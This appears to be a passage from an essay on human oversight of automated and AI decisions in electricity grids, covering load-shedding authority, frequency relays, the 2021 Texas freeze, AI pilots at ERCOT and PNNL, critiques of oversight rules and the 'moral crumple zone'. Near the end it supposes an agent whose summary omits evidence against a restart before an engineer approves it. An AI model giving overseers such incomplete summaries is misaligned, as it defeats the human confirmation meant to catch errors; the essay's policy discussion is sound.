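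Authority to cut power would not have been enough on its own, because an operator who doesn't know about an emergency has no reason to use it. Even an operator who does know faces an awkward choice, because people will certainly notice the power cut but not the larger blackout it prevented. The task force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut supply under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to say publicly that such cuts were not a sign of operator failure.

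### Relays that cut supply automatically

Some emergencies leave no time even for a phone call. The North American grid's alternating current runs at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. If a large power station suddenly fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

Relays in local substations measure the grid's frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls below set limits. The first limit is typically between 59.3 and 59.5 hertz, and lower limits trigger further cuts. A relay can act in a fraction of a second, before an operator could read an alarm. Engineers use simulations to choose the limits and the size of each cut in advance, much as nuclear engineers choose the limits for shutting down a reactor.

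A relay also has a much simpler task than an AI agent diagnosing a fault. Low frequency means that demand exceeds supply, and disconnecting customers reduces demand, so the relay can work without identifying which power station failed or why.

Texas came close to relying on its relays during a severe freeze in February 2021. The frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the first relay limit of 59.3, and recovered after operators ordered large power cuts. It was below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and many more generators could have disconnected if it had stayed there for nine. The cuts probably prevented a collapse of the whole Texas grid, but they left millions of people without power, many of them for days in freezing homes.

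### AI in grid control rooms

Grid organisations mostly present AI as an aid to operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give operators real-time insights and recommendations so they can decide faster. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with AWS to test tools that could help with decisions such as where to shut off power during wildfires. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes a PNNL researcher who wants to "augment human oversight" without giving operators too much information.

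NERC has joined an initiative led by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, to assess AI before utilities use it in critical operations. The initiative's framework will cover levels of autonomy, ways AI can fail and guardrails, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that understanding the benefits and risks would be critical. Neither his statement nor NERC's participation is yet a position on which actions an AI system may take without human confirmation.

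Existing standards largely leave open whether a person must confirm an agent's actions. According to a post on Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity standards contain nothing for or against AI, because NERC wrote almost all of them before generative AI became important. COM-002's repeat-back rule covers spoken orders between two people. If an agent sent the order to cut 100 megawatts directly to the switches, no second operator would repeat it. Software could check that the command arrived intact, but a utility would still have to decide who, if anyone, should check whether the cut was necessary.

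### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies on algorithms that governments use in decisions about people. Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. They often defer to an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule it, they may reject good advice.

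The second objection follows from this. If a government can answer concerns about a flawed algorithm by promising that an official will review the output, it may adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to improve or reject. The review makes the algorithm look legitimate without making it much safer.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Nuclear regulators already apply part of this approach: they don't credit an operator's action until the plant's owner has shown that crews can perform it in time.

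The criticism that human oversight gives false reassurance applies only partly to Article 14. The Act requires oversight in addition to accuracy, robustness and its other requirements, so an overseer can't legally make up for a system that fails them. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that oversight is effective, so assigning someone to watch it isn't enough. But if regulators accept a stop button and a training certificate as proof of effective oversight, the overseer could still give false reassurance.

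Green's argument is weaker when an organisation would use the system even without oversight. In that case, a reviewer who catches one error in ten is better than none, provided that the delay and false rejections do less harm than the caught errors would have done. The danger is greatest when a regulator or manager allows the system because they were promised human review.

### Who takes the blame

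The overseer may also be blamed for the system's failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

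One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts emphasised operator error although the information in the control room was misleading. An engineer who approves an agent's restart at 3 a.m. could be in the same position. The log would show the engineer's name and the time of approval, but perhaps not that the agent's summary omitted the evidence against a restart.

Even if confirmation catches few errors, there is a reasonable case for requiring it, because somebody must answer for the decision. An agent can't compensate a customer or lose its job. Without a named person, the software company, the operator and the managers can all blame one another. A customer whose supply was cut off, or someone the police wrongly stopped, should be able to find out who was responsible and demand an explanation.

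However, the responsible person could be the manager who gave the agent standing permission, chose its limits and decided how much evidence the engineer would see, rather than the engineer who confirmed the action. The manager had more time than the engineer and more control over the risk. Nobody confirms a relay's action, for example, but the organisations that design and operate the relay scheme are still accountable for it.

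The law can support this by placing duties on organisations, as the AI Act does for providers and deployers and NERC's standards do for utilities and grid operators. Those duties don't stop a company from blaming its own engineer afterwards. The 2003 task force's proposal to protect operators who follow approved guidelines addresses that problem more directly, because it lets operators hold real authority without fearing punishment for using it properly.
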